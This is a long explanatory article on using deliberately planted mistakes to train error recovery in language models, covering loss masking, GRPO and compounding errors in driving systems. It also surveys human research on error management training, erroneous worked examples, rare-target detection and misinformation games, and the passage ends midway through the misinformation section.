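# Learning from planted mistakes as a way to train error recovery in AI

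## What a planted mistake is and what recovery from it means

A planted mistake is an error that someone deliberately puts into the material a learner works from, so that the learner practises noticing and repairing it. Instructors use planted mistakes with people, and developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use them too. These developers start a model from a flawed piece of reasoning and train it to recover, which means reaching a correct result from a context that contains a mistake. The main worry is overcorrection, in which the model rejects or changes correct parts of the context.

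Suppose a model has to finish multiplying 1234 by 5678, and someone has already written the start of the working. The four partial products (9872, 8638, 7404 and 6170) are right. The next line adds 9872 to 86380, which is the second product shifted one place, and gives 106252 instead of 96252. The mistake is in the leftmost column, which comes to 9 but is treated as 10. If the model builds on that line and makes no other mistake, it ends at 7016652, exactly 10,000 too high. To reach the right answer, 7006652, it has to correct a line that is already in the working. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025), the source of this example, tested whether small models learn to correct themselves by imitating such repairs.

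### How a model continues a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. A wrong sum in the working therefore becomes part of the input for every later line, just as a correct one would.

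A chain of reasoning, often called a "chain of thought", is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. A prefix is the opening part of an answer or chain of reasoning, which the model must continue. Chat systems divide text into user turns and model turns. Prefilling means placing a prefix in the model's turn as if the model had written it. No label within that turn distinguishes the inserted tokens from those the model generated.

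The origin of a mistake still matters. An own error is one that the model in training produces itself, so it is a kind of mistake that model is likely to make. An outside error comes from a rule, a person or another model, and may be one that the model in training would almost never make. In reinforcement learning, a model's way of choosing what to write is called its policy, so own errors are called on-policy and outside errors off-policy. Strictly, as Lambert explains, on-policy data come from the model exactly as it currently stands, but many researchers also count the output of an earlier version of the same model. A failed attempt that a model wrote before training began is an own error in this looser sense, but only roughly one in the strict sense.

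### Training by imitation and training by reward

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model finished examples and adjusts it so that each token of the example becomes more probable. It does this by lowering the loss, which is the sum of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Fine-tuning on the flawed multiplication would therefore also teach the model to write the mistaken 106252.

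The remedy is a loss mask, a setting that keeps chosen words from counting as targets. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of training models to follow instructions, gives the usual formula:

L = −Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁) × mⱼ

Here tⱼ is the token at position j, and mⱼ is 1 if that token is a target and 0 if it is not. Developers routinely set m to 0 for the user's words, because the model has to answer questions but doesn't have to predict them. Wu and colleagues also set it to 0 for the wrong addition, but kept the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct addition that followed as targets. The model could still read the wrong addition because they didn't change the attention mask, a separate setting that controls what a model can read. The model was therefore trained to write what came after the mistake, but not to make the mistake itself.

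Reinforcement learning with a checkable answer doesn't need a finished example. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The program can be very simple; *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) mentions unit tests for code and exact-match checks. A planted prefix counts as part of the problem here, so training puts no weight on its tokens and scores only what the model adds.

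Much of this work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It judges each answer against the other answers to the same prompt. The score, called the advantage, is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Suppose the model writes four continuations of the flawed multiplication. One arrives at 7006652 and earns 1; the other three go wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. The successful answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. (Some software divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation, which turns the numbers into 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that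 affect the estimate.)

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all four right in about 81% of groups, and the effort spent on those groups is wasted. If it starts from a flawed prefix that cuts its success rate to 50%, only one group in eight will be entirely right or entirely wrong. This gives developers a reason to plant mistakes that has little to do with recovery, and *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on it.

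Researchers disagree about dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers get the same result. In a group of sixteen answers with one success, that success gets an advantage of 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it. In an evenly split group, each success gets 1 with the division and 0.5 without it. Some researchers drop the division for this reason. Lambert points out a drawback of dropping it, which is that prompts the model solves only once in many tries may be the hardest ones, and the rare success is then worth a lot. A single recovery from a very misleading prefix would be such a success.

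### Why correct examples alone leave a learner stranded

Planting mistakes is necessary because good examples contain no mistakes for a learner to recover from. Researchers on self-driving cars ran into this problem long before language models were in wide use. Suppose a system learns from recordings of a careful driver who keeps to the middle of the lane. In nearly every frame, the car is centred and the right response is to go straight. When the system itself drives, it will at some point drift a little to the left. The camera then shows a view that hardly occurs in the recordings, and the system has no example of steering back, so its next error adds to the last.

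*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how mistakes can compound in imitation learning. A learner that errs with probability ε at each step, as measured on the situations the expert meets, would make about Tε mistakes over T steps if each mistake stayed isolated. The guarantee for plain imitation is much weaker, allowing the learner's total cost to exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Roughly, this is because there are T chances to go wrong, and a mistake at any of them can spoil all the remaining steps.

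The bound is tight in the sense that, on some tasks, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. Ross and colleagues quote the formula for one such task, a sequence in which each output is the input for the next step. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if no mistake led to another, and 17.7 over 200 steps.

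Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in every situation the learner reaches, adds these to the training data and repeats. The extra cost then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows linearly with T. If a mistake cannot be undone, there is no recovery to practise, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

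DAgger trains a model on its own errors and needs an expert on call. Planting mistakes is a related method that takes less effort, because the trainer creates the off-course situations. NVIDIA's engineers did this in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), where two extra cameras, mounted to the left and right, photographed the road as a badly placed car would see it. Without such pictures, they wrote, the car would slowly drift off the road.

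Wu and colleagues took a more recent example as their model. The company comma.ai trained a driving system purely by imitation, and on a real car it drifted until it straddled the lane boundary. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) fixed this by training in simulated video, where they could shift the camera away from the human driver's path and teach the system to steer back. The simulator received the car's true later position and supplied the correct steering for a shifted view by planning a path that converged on that position. In one published run, they commanded a half-metre deviation to the left and the simulated car returned. The resulting system now drives cars in openpilot, the company's driver-assistance software.

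*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows the same contrast in two versions of a driving model that start near the edge of the road. The version trained by imitation runs off the road, while the version that had practised in simulation slows down and corrects its course. This is only one illustrated case, but it fits the theory well.

Goff and colleagues also report a problem that matters for every kind of planted mistake. One type of simulator made its shifted views by distorting real pictures, and larger shifts produced larger distortions. The driving system learned to work out the correct steering from the distortions, which don't appear on a real road. Similarly, if a rule plants every error by swapping a random digit, a language model may get good at spotting swapped digits but no better at spotting its own mistakes.

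It is less clear how far the squared growth applies to language models. Long arithmetic is close to the bad case, since one wrong sum ruins everything that depends on it. But an essay with a wrong date in its second paragraph may be fine from the third paragraph on. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text in which people correct themselves, so the assumption that they learn only from correct examples is only partly true.

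### What counts as recovery

A correct final answer can hide quite different behaviour. Four abilities are worth keeping apart:

- **Noticing** that something in the context is wrong.
- **Locating** the mistake, which in the multiplication means the first addition and none of the partial products.
- **Repairing** it, by replacing 106252 with 96252 and carrying the new figure through.
- **Leaving correct work alone**, both in the sound parts of a flawed context and in a context with no mistake at all.

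A model can have some of these abilities without the others. One that redoes the whole multiplication will get the right answer without locating the mistake. A reward based on the final answer treats this the same as a precise repair, and because GRPO gives every token of a successful answer the same credit, a pointless re-check of a correct product gets as much credit as the repair. Models also commonly notice a mistake without repairing it. Wu and colleagues scored the two abilities separately and found that one of their models flagged 78% of the multiplication errors that a sister model had made unprompted, but repaired only 40%. They did not grade needless corrections, so their figures don't measure the fourth ability.

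That ability needs a separate test that mixes sound contexts with flawed ones. Each trial then has one of four outcomes. "Override" means the model rejects or changes something in the context, and "keep" means it builds on what is there.

| | Model overrides the context | Model keeps the context |
|---|---|---|
| **Context is flawed** | Hit | Miss |
| **Context is sound** | False alarm (overcorrection) | Correct acceptance |

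The hit rate H is the share of flawed contexts that the model overrides. The false-alarm rate F is the share of sound contexts that it overrides. Overriding a flawed context counts as a hit even if the repair is bad.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, turns the two rates into two more useful numbers. Suppose that every context gives the model some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Flawed contexts give more on average, but the two kinds overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. The model overrides whenever the evidence passes some cutoff. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, counted in standard deviations:

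d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model cannot tell flawed contexts from sound ones at all. The threshold is the position of the cutoff, measured from the midpoint between the peaks:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the model needs a lot of evidence before it overrides, and a negative c means that it overrides readily.

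Suppose a model overrides 84% of flawed contexts and 16% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. After training on planted mistakes, it overrides 98% of flawed contexts and 50% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 2.05 and a c of −1.03. The model tells flawed contexts from sound ones about as well as before, but it objects more readily. A developer who tested only on flawed contexts would see the rise from 84% to 98% and might wrongly conclude that the model had become better at finding mistakes.

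Whether that is a bad trade depends on the flawed share, the fraction of contexts that contain a mistake. If half of them do, the model in this example makes the right decision 84% of the time before training and 74% after. If one in twenty does, it is right 84% of the time before training and 52% after, while a model that never overrode anything would be right 95% of the time. These percentages give a miss and a false alarm equal weight. If a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, a low threshold may still be the better choice.

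## What people learn from making mistakes and from being shown them

Psychologists have compared error-prone training with error-free training since the 1980s. In most experiments people made their own errors, but in some an instructor planted mistakes for learners to find or discuss. The benefits are larger when people make their own errors, which limits how well this research supports planting mistakes for language models.

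### How error management training works

The best-studied method is error management training. The trainer first gives people a little basic information, such as a list of commands or a two-page manual, but no instructions for any particular task. People then work alone on tasks that are too hard for them, so they make many mistakes. The trainer tells them that mistakes are useful, using slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!", which are also on a poster beside the screen. The trainer repeats the slogans during the session and gives no other help to people who get stuck.

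The early experiments taught people to use word processors. Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues (2003), in *Integrating Errors into the Training Process*, describe typical errors from one of them. People pressed Ctrl-T instead of Ctrl-D to delete a letter, or landed in the margin settings when they tried to change some text. In the fifth and sixth hours the trainers set tasks that nobody had managed in pilot tests, such as typing the Danish word "Øre" in the 1980s program WordStar. Some people in the pilot tests had become so frustrated that they stopped looking at the screen, which showed what their last command had done. The trainers wrote the slogans, including "Look at the screen", to counter this.

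The usual comparison is error-avoidant training, which resembles an ordinary software tutorial. People follow written steps that lead to the right result, and if they still make a mistake, the trainer corrects it immediately without explanation.

Neither method uses planted mistakes. In error management training, learners work with mistakes they make themselves, called "own errors" in the terms used for language models, and the trainer chooses tasks that produce plenty of them.

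### What the experiments found

*Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 experiments with 2,183 people in total. It expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The overall average was 0.44 in favour of error management training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person trained this way does better than about 67% of the comparison group. That figure would be 50% if there were no difference between the groups. The table gives the main breakdowns, and its last column converts each d to this percentage.

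| Comparison | Studies | Average d | Share of the comparison group that the average error-trained person beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 24 | 0.44 | 67% |
| Performance during training | 4 | −0.15 | 44% |
| Performance after training | 20 | 0.56 | 71% |
| Test tasks similar to the practice tasks | 13 | 0.20 | 58% |
| Test tasks with a new structure | 11 | 0.80 | 79% |
| Compared with step-by-step instruction | 16 | 0.58 | 72% |
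| Compared with free exploration without encouragement | 13 | 0.19 | 58% |

Adaptive transfer is success on test tasks with a new structure. If people practised inserting a table with three rows and three columns, inserting one with four rows and four columns is a similar task. Making a bar chart for the first time has a new structure, because repeating the practised steps won't produce one. Error management training had its largest effect on tasks with a new structure and gave no advantage during practice. The estimated effect during practice, −0.15, comes from only four studies and is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so on its own it doesn't show that errors hurt performance at that stage.

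In an experiment reported in her dissertation, *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, Keith taught 110 students a computer program using either error-avoidant or error management training. The error-avoidant group did better during training, but the error management group did better afterwards on novel tasks, so comparing the groups only during training would have shown the wrong method to be better for novel tasks.

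The figure of 0.80 probably overstates what a new trial would find. The 11 studies behind it had about 49 people each on average, against 127 in the studies that used similar tasks, and small studies give more erratic results. All six studies from before 1995 gave a d between 0.95 and 1.44, but only one of the 18 later ones reached that range. When a study had tests of differing difficulty, Keith and Frese counted only the hardest, where their theory predicts the most benefit. However, 11 of the 24 studies were unpublished, so their analysis was not limited to the positive results that journals tend to publish.

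It is also unclear how far the result extends. Of the 24 experiments, 18 taught software, three taught database searching and three used a computer simulation of decision-making. None measured performance on the job. The method has since succeeded in at least one randomised trial in medicine, in which 150 emergency medicine residents learned to read CT scans of the head. Residents whose training led them to make more errors went on to make fewer diagnostic errors on new scans than those who practised with few errors or learned passively.

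### Why encouragement makes a difference

In error management training, unlike in a tutorial, people explore freely and the trainer encourages errors. To separate the effects of these two features, Heimbeck and colleagues taught the spreadsheet program Excel to 87 students in three groups of 29. One group explored with slogans that encouraged errors, another explored without them, and the third followed step-by-step instructions. Everyone trained for 45 minutes, took a test straight afterwards and took a harder one about a week later.

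The group with the slogans did best on both tests. On the difficult tasks in the second test, it completed 3.5 steps on average, compared with 2.1 for people who explored without encouragement and 1.6 for people who followed instructions. The last two groups did not differ significantly on any measure. So exposing people to errors did not reliably help them unless somebody also told them what errors were good for. (The unencouraged explorers did score slightly higher than the instructed group on all four measures, by roughly 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations, and groups of 29 are too small to rule out a benefit of that size.)

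The wider evidence for the slogans is weaker than this experiment suggests. In Keith and Frese's meta-analysis, the comparison with unencouraged exploration gave a d of only 0.19. They called it significant using a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect above zero. The more usual two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.09, above the customary 0.05 threshold.

In *Self-Regulation in Error Management Training*, Keith and Frese (2005) studied what people gain from errors and encouragement together by having 55 students think aloud while they learned PowerPoint. They expected the benefit to come from emotion control, which is keeping frustration and worry from taking attention away from the task, and from metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking, for instance by planning a step, watching what it does and asking whether it worked.

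The students spent half an hour copying printed slides, and then had 36 minutes to copy three harder ones. The error management groups did better than the error-avoidant group on parts of the test that needed functions they had not practised (d = 0.75), but no better on the familiar parts. The researchers measured metacognition by the share of a student's spoken remarks that involved planning, monitoring or evaluating, and emotion control by questionnaire. Both were higher after error management training, and both were associated with higher scores on the unfamiliar parts. Once the researchers controlled for these two measures, the training method no longer predicted those scores.

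This result doesn't quite establish cause and effect. The students filled in the emotion questionnaire after the test, so those who had done badly may have remembered themselves as less calm, as Keith and Frese acknowledge. Keith and Frese also tried to raise metacognition directly by giving one of the error management groups an extra list of questions to ask themselves, such as "What is my problem? What am I trying to achieve?" These students asked more questions and said they learned more from their errors, but their test scores were not significantly better. If metacognition were what made the training work, one would expect more of it to help. Keith and Frese suggest that the practice was too short for the extra questions to improve scores.

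The two explanations have different implications for language models. A model can learn to stop and check its work partway through a chain of reasoning, and this habit could help on unfamiliar problems. Emotion control has no obvious counterpart in the training methods. If much of the human benefit comes from people being less upset by their errors, its size is a poor guide to how much a model would gain.

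Researchers also disagree about who benefits. Gully and colleagues (2002) found that error training worked better for people with high cognitive ability and openness to new experience. In Keith's experiment with 110 students, however, cognitive ability predicted scores on the novel tasks only after error-avoidant training, so less able students were not at a disadvantage after error management training. In *The effectiveness of error management training with working-aged adults*, Carter and Beier tested 161 adults with an average age of about 40 and found that the effect of the instructions depended on the combination of age and ability. Most of the other experiments used university students, who vary less in both.

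### Solving problems before instruction

Productive failure is a classroom method in which students learn from their own errors. They first try to solve a problem that needs a concept they haven't been taught, such as inventing a measure of how consistent a footballer's scoring is before they have heard of standard deviation. Most of their attempts fail or fall short. The teacher then explains the concept by building on those attempts, and this explanation is as much a part of the method as the failure.

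Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found a moderate advantage for having students solve problems before instruction rather than after it. In an interview with Tech & Learning, *Study: Productive Failure a Success in Education*, Sinha said that second and fifth graders did not get the same advantage as older students, and that instruction first works just as well for learning to carry out a procedure, such as computing a standard deviation. The advantage appears when students have to understand why the procedure works or apply it to a different kind of problem. Similarly, people in error management training gained most on tasks that they could not solve by repeating what they had practised.

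*Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), a press release from ETH Zurich, where both researchers worked, also reports a success in one of the university's own courses. About 60% of students chose to do extra exercises designed to make them fail before the lectures, and their pass rate was 20% higher than the course's historical rate of 55%. But students who volunteer for extra work would probably have passed more often anyway, so the meta-analysis is much better evidence.

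In *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021), Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel compared students who attempted a problem themselves before a lesson with students who observed another person's whole process of failing. Among the observers, those who knew more beforehand gained more conceptual knowledge from the lesson. Among students who made their own attempts, prior knowledge made no difference to the test results. This is probably because observers need some knowledge to see why an attempt fails, whereas students who are stuck on a problem at least know that they are stuck.

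### Errors at work

Companies cannot easily run training experiments on their whole staff, so researchers have asked whether firms that handle errors openly do better. *Organizational error management culture and its impact on performance* (van Dyck, Baer and colleagues, 2005) describes a culture in which people talk about errors and are quick to detect, analyse and correct them. In two studies in two European countries, the first covering 65 Dutch organisations, firms where this culture was stronger performed better.

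The Dutch study measured culture and performance at only one point in time, so profitable firms may just find it easier to be relaxed about errors. Even if the culture does improve performance, it may do so by helping firms catch errors early. That would be a reason to practise detecting and repairing errors, but it wouldn't show that anyone should produce more of them to practise on.

In *Team Error Management Training*, Gray (2019) tested the training's effect in an experiment with 97 teams of three people. Teams that received error management training worked more efficiently when they had to adapt, and their members felt safer raising problems with one another. This feeling of safety may be important for people but irrelevant for a model that works alone.

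### Mistakes that an instructor plants

Mathematics teachers often use worked examples, which are complete solutions for students to study. An incorrect worked example (or "erroneous example") contains one or more errors. For example, a fictional pupil might continue the sequence 0.0, 0.4, 0.8 with 0.12 and 0.16, having treated the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers and added four each time. The student has to find the mistake, explain it and correct the sequence to 1.2 and 1.6. Giving a student an incorrect worked example is the closest human equivalent to giving a language model a flawed prefix.

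*Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples* (McLaren, Adams and Mayer, 2015) tested such exercises on decimals with 390 middle school pupils. One group worked on erroneous examples in a web-based program. The other solved the same problems and explained their solutions, and the program told both groups whether their work was correct. The groups did equally well on a test straight afterwards. A week later the erroneous examples group was ahead (d = 0.33), although these pupils had enjoyed the lessons less. *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, by Adams, McLaren and colleagues, had found the same pattern in an earlier trial with 208 pupils. *Learning Math from Errors*, by The Learning Scientists, reports that the pupils who corrected errors in that earlier trial were also better at judging how well they were doing on the tests.

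Both groups in the 2015 trial got explanation prompts and feedback, so it fairly compares finding errors with solving problems. It had no correct examples, so it can't show whether a flawed solution is better to study than a correct one. A 2011 classroom trial with 255 pupils did include correct examples, and the erroneous ones were no better than either correct examples or partly supported problem solving.

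Several other results are also disappointing. *Refuting Misconceptions* (Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and Vorobeva, 2020) compared two computer tutors for fractions, one with erroneous examples and one with ordinary problems, and found no significant difference in learning. Students who knew little about fractions gained somewhat more from the erroneous examples, but this difference could also have been due to chance. The same group reported a similar result in a conference paper, *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning* (Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues).

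The newest meta-analysis, *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025), found an average benefit close to zero. It combined 177 effects from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with problem solving. The average effect was 0.136 on a scale almost identical to d. By the same conversion as before, the average student who studied errors would do better than about 55% of those in the comparison groups.

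In their data, students learned more from erroneous examples when the material explained the error or asked them to explain it than when it did neither. This fits an experiment in *Evoking Learning by Examples through Reducing Misconceptions and Highlighting Procedures* (Barbieri and Silla, 2023), where students who had worked with incorrect examples explained procedures more in terms of principles, and these better explanations accounted for their gains in problem solving. A correct final answer doesn't require such an explanation, so training that rewards only the answer could miss what makes erroneous examples useful to people.

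*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 effects from 55 studies and found that worked examples improve mathematics scores, with an average effect of 0.48. Studies that used only correct examples showed larger benefits than studies that used incorrect examples, alone or mixed with correct ones. Prompts to explain an example lowered the benefit, which seems to contradict the finding by Alemdag and colleagues.

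The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. Most of the studies in the 2023 analysis used correct examples, and a prompt to explain a clear and correct solution may only take up a student's time. But a student has little to learn from a wrong solution without knowing why it is wrong. This explanation is a guess that neither team tested.

The advantage for correct examples is also uncertain. An earlier version of the same analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues, 2022), covered 185 effects from 49 studies and found that the type of example made no significant difference. Only seven of its 40 articles used incorrect examples. The advantage appeared after a modest change in the list of studies, so another change could remove it. The comparison is also between different studies, whose pupils and lessons differed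 in many ways besides the type of example. It is still reasonable to conclude that incorrect examples are not generally better than correct ones and should not replace them.

Outside mathematics there are fewer trials, but the results are more encouraging. Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006) trained firefighters with stories based on real incidents. One group read stories in which the officer in charge made errors, such as underestimating the resources needed, and the other read success stories. Keith and Frese report that the first group identified more problems in new scenarios they read later. This measure doesn't count false alarms, so the difference could equally be due to better judgement or to a greater readiness to call something a problem.

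Lorenzet, Salas and Tannenbaum (2005) studied guided errors, in which the trainer leads people into a chosen error and helps them out of it. Trainees who were led into errors this way performed better and felt more confident than those who practised without errors. Ivancic and Hesketh (2000) found that error training in a driving simulator led to better performance on later tests than error-free training. Gray describes a related result from Baldwin (1992), who trained people by showing them examples of behaviour. People who saw both good and bad examples applied the lessons to new situations better than people who saw only good ones.

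Keith and Frese excluded the studies by Joung, Lorenzet, Ivancic and their colleagues from the meta-analysis because the training departed from the standard method. In some studies people looked at errors the researchers had selected, and in some they got no encouraging instructions. The main figures of 0.44 and 0.80 therefore include no evidence on planted mistakes of this kind.

Learners can also plant mistakes in their own work. Four papers published between 2022 and 2024 reported that students remember material better if they deliberately write down something wrong while the right answer is in front of them. The researchers named this the derring effect, from "deliberate erring". A separate team then ran two preregistered experiments, committing to their analysis in advance, and did not find the effect in either.

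### Surprise and variety

Airline pilots practise handling planted failures throughout their careers, in simulators where instructors can make an engine fail at any time, but they often know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested airline pilots on emergencies that they routinely rehearse, including stalls and engine failures on take-off. The pilots responded well and similarly to one another when an emergency came in the form they knew from training, but their responses were worse and varied greatly when it came unexpectedly. They had learned the manoeuvres but had less practice in recognising when to use them.

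Landman and colleagues (2018) gave one group of pilots varied, hard-to-predict simulator failures, while another group practised in a more predictable way. The first group coped better when a new failure later surprised them. These were small simulator studies, and an emergency in a simulator is never a complete surprise, but they suggest the same danger as comma.ai's distorted pictures, which is that a learner can do well in training by recognising the exercise.

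### When errors get in the way

Some psychologists have long argued that trainers should prevent errors. B. F. Skinner compared errors to punishment, which may suppress a behaviour without teaching the learner what to do instead, and designed teaching machines that kept errors to a minimum. David Ausubel warned that people who make errors are practising the wrong method. Albert Bandura thought that learners waste most of the effort they spend on errors and do better by watching someone perform the task correctly.

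Error training had its worst result in an experiment by Debowski, Wood and Bandura (2001), who taught people to search electronic databases. Those who explored and made errors did 0.73 standard deviations worse than those who had guidance and immediate correction. One possible explanation is poor feedback, since a bad search still returns a list of records and a beginner may not see that the list is poor. In the meta-analysis by Keith and Frese, the average d was 0.56 for tasks with clear feedback and 0.19 for tasks without it. The difference narrowly missed significance, and the two people who classified the studies agreed less about feedback than about anything else. Unclear feedback is probably only part of the reason, because another experiment on database searching, by Wood and colleagues (2000), gave a d of 0.69 in favour of error training, though the comparison group there had no guidance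 either.

There is better evidence that people need to find out the right answer. People who get a test question wrong and are not corrected rarely get it right on a retest. They also tend to learn less from hearing that they were wrong than that they were right, even when either message would let them work out the answer. Psychologists call this the tune-out effect. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, repeated the experiments and found that corrective feedback reduces the effect, as does presenting the outcome as a loss.

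The clearest case for avoiding errors comes from people with severe memory loss. Therapists often teach them by errorless learning, which means giving the answer before the person guesses. If someone guesses wrong and then forgets the correction, the wrong guess may still come to mind more easily the next time. A healthy learner avoids this by remembering that the guess was wrong. Fine-tuning a language model on flawed text without a loss mask creates a similar problem.

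## When practice with planted threats makes people suspicious

Nobody counted false alarms in the study of firefighters, so it is unclear whether reading about officers' errors improved the firefighters' judgement. Researchers studying visual search and misinformation have counted both hits and false alarms, and found that practice with bad examples often just made people more likely to object, whether or not anything was wrong. The best evidence of better judgement comes from training that also gave people feedback on good examples.

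### How the number of targets changes what people see

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images, a rough imitation of baggage X-rays, for a target object. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss more targets when they are rare the prevalence effect.

When Wolfe and VanWert (2010) put a target in 98% of simulated bags, false alarms went up. They then raised and lowered the prevalence gradually over 1,000 trials. People's threshold for reporting a target shifted with prevalence, but their sensitivity stayed about the same. People also gave up on a search sooner when targets were rare, so a change of threshold doesn't explain every extra miss. Some laboratory misses are slips in which people press "nothing there" too fast and would take it back if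 they could.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. A grant summary on Grantome reports this effect in screening for cervical cancer, breast cancer and airport baggage threats. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested it in a working hospital by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists reviewed the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

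Adjusting the threshold in this way is mostly sensible. If nearly every bag is harmless, a vague shape in one of them is probably harmless too. Problems arise when people practise at one prevalence and work at another, and the effect depends on feedback. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots that ranged from purple to blue, and gradually made the blue ones rare. Without feedback, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers had warned them about this. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that people who learn after each trial whether they were right become more reluctant to report a rare target, which is the usual prevalence effect. Without feedback, they become more willing to report it. So someone who has practised on a lot of flawed material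 won't necessarily become less suspicious once flaws are rare.

### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people are most likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener finds out afterwards whether they caught it. Screeners then see threats more often and get feedback that the job otherwise lacks.

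Laboratory evidence supports the idea. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways of getting people to adopt a better threshold when targets were rare. Most failed, but interrupting the search with short bursts of practice worked. Targets were common in these bursts, and people got full feedback. They then kept the better threshold through long stretches with few targets and no feedback. The planted targets were useful because they made people more suspicious. Airports want a lower threshold because missing a bomb is much worse than opening a harmless suitcase.

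Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports also use the planted threats to measure screeners' detection performance. But one screener sees too few planted threats in a short period for a reliable score. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling the data, using a large library of threats that represent what screeners have to find, and allowing for how hard each image is, since a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is harder to spot than a pistol lying flat. Even then, the airport has to count each screener's false alarms as well as the hits.

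The planted threats have to look real as well. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out that some of the projected images look artificial, which could undermine the method. A screener who learns to spot the artefacts will score well on the fakes but get little better at finding real bombs. Similarly, comma.ai's driving system learned to steer by the distortions in its training pictures.

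### The dispute over misinformation games

Bad News is a free browser game in which the player runs a fake news site and tries to gain followers. Over about 15 minutes, the player uses six manipulation techniques, such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. Its designers call this inoculation, because the game exposes players to a weakened dose of misinformation that is meant to protect them later. People have played it more than a million times. In most early studies, players rated the reliability of headlines on a seven-point scale before and after the game, and they rated false headlines as less reliable afterwards.

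That result is to be expected whether the game taught people to recognise misinformation or to distrust everything. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the data from five papers on Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, to find out which it was. In one of these papers, participants had rated 18 false items and three true ones, but the published analysis left out the true ones.

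They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Unlike d′, the AUC doesn't require the evidence to follow two bell curves of equal width. They separately measured the general tendency to call things false.

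People who played the games got slightly better at telling true from false (d = 0.17), but so did the control groups, who played Tetris or did nothing (d = 0.09). The difference of 0.08 was far from significant. The shift towards calling everything false was 0.57 with the games and 0.16 without them, a significant difference of 0.41.

One large study seemed to show that Bad News improves discrimination. Among its 13,564 players, the AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. However, the two true items were about Donald Trump wanting to build a border wall and Britain leaving the European Union. Nearly everyone knew these were true and rated them close to the top of the scale, so a general rise in suspicion was unlikely to lower their ratings much. The researchers had made up the false items, which were less clear-cut.

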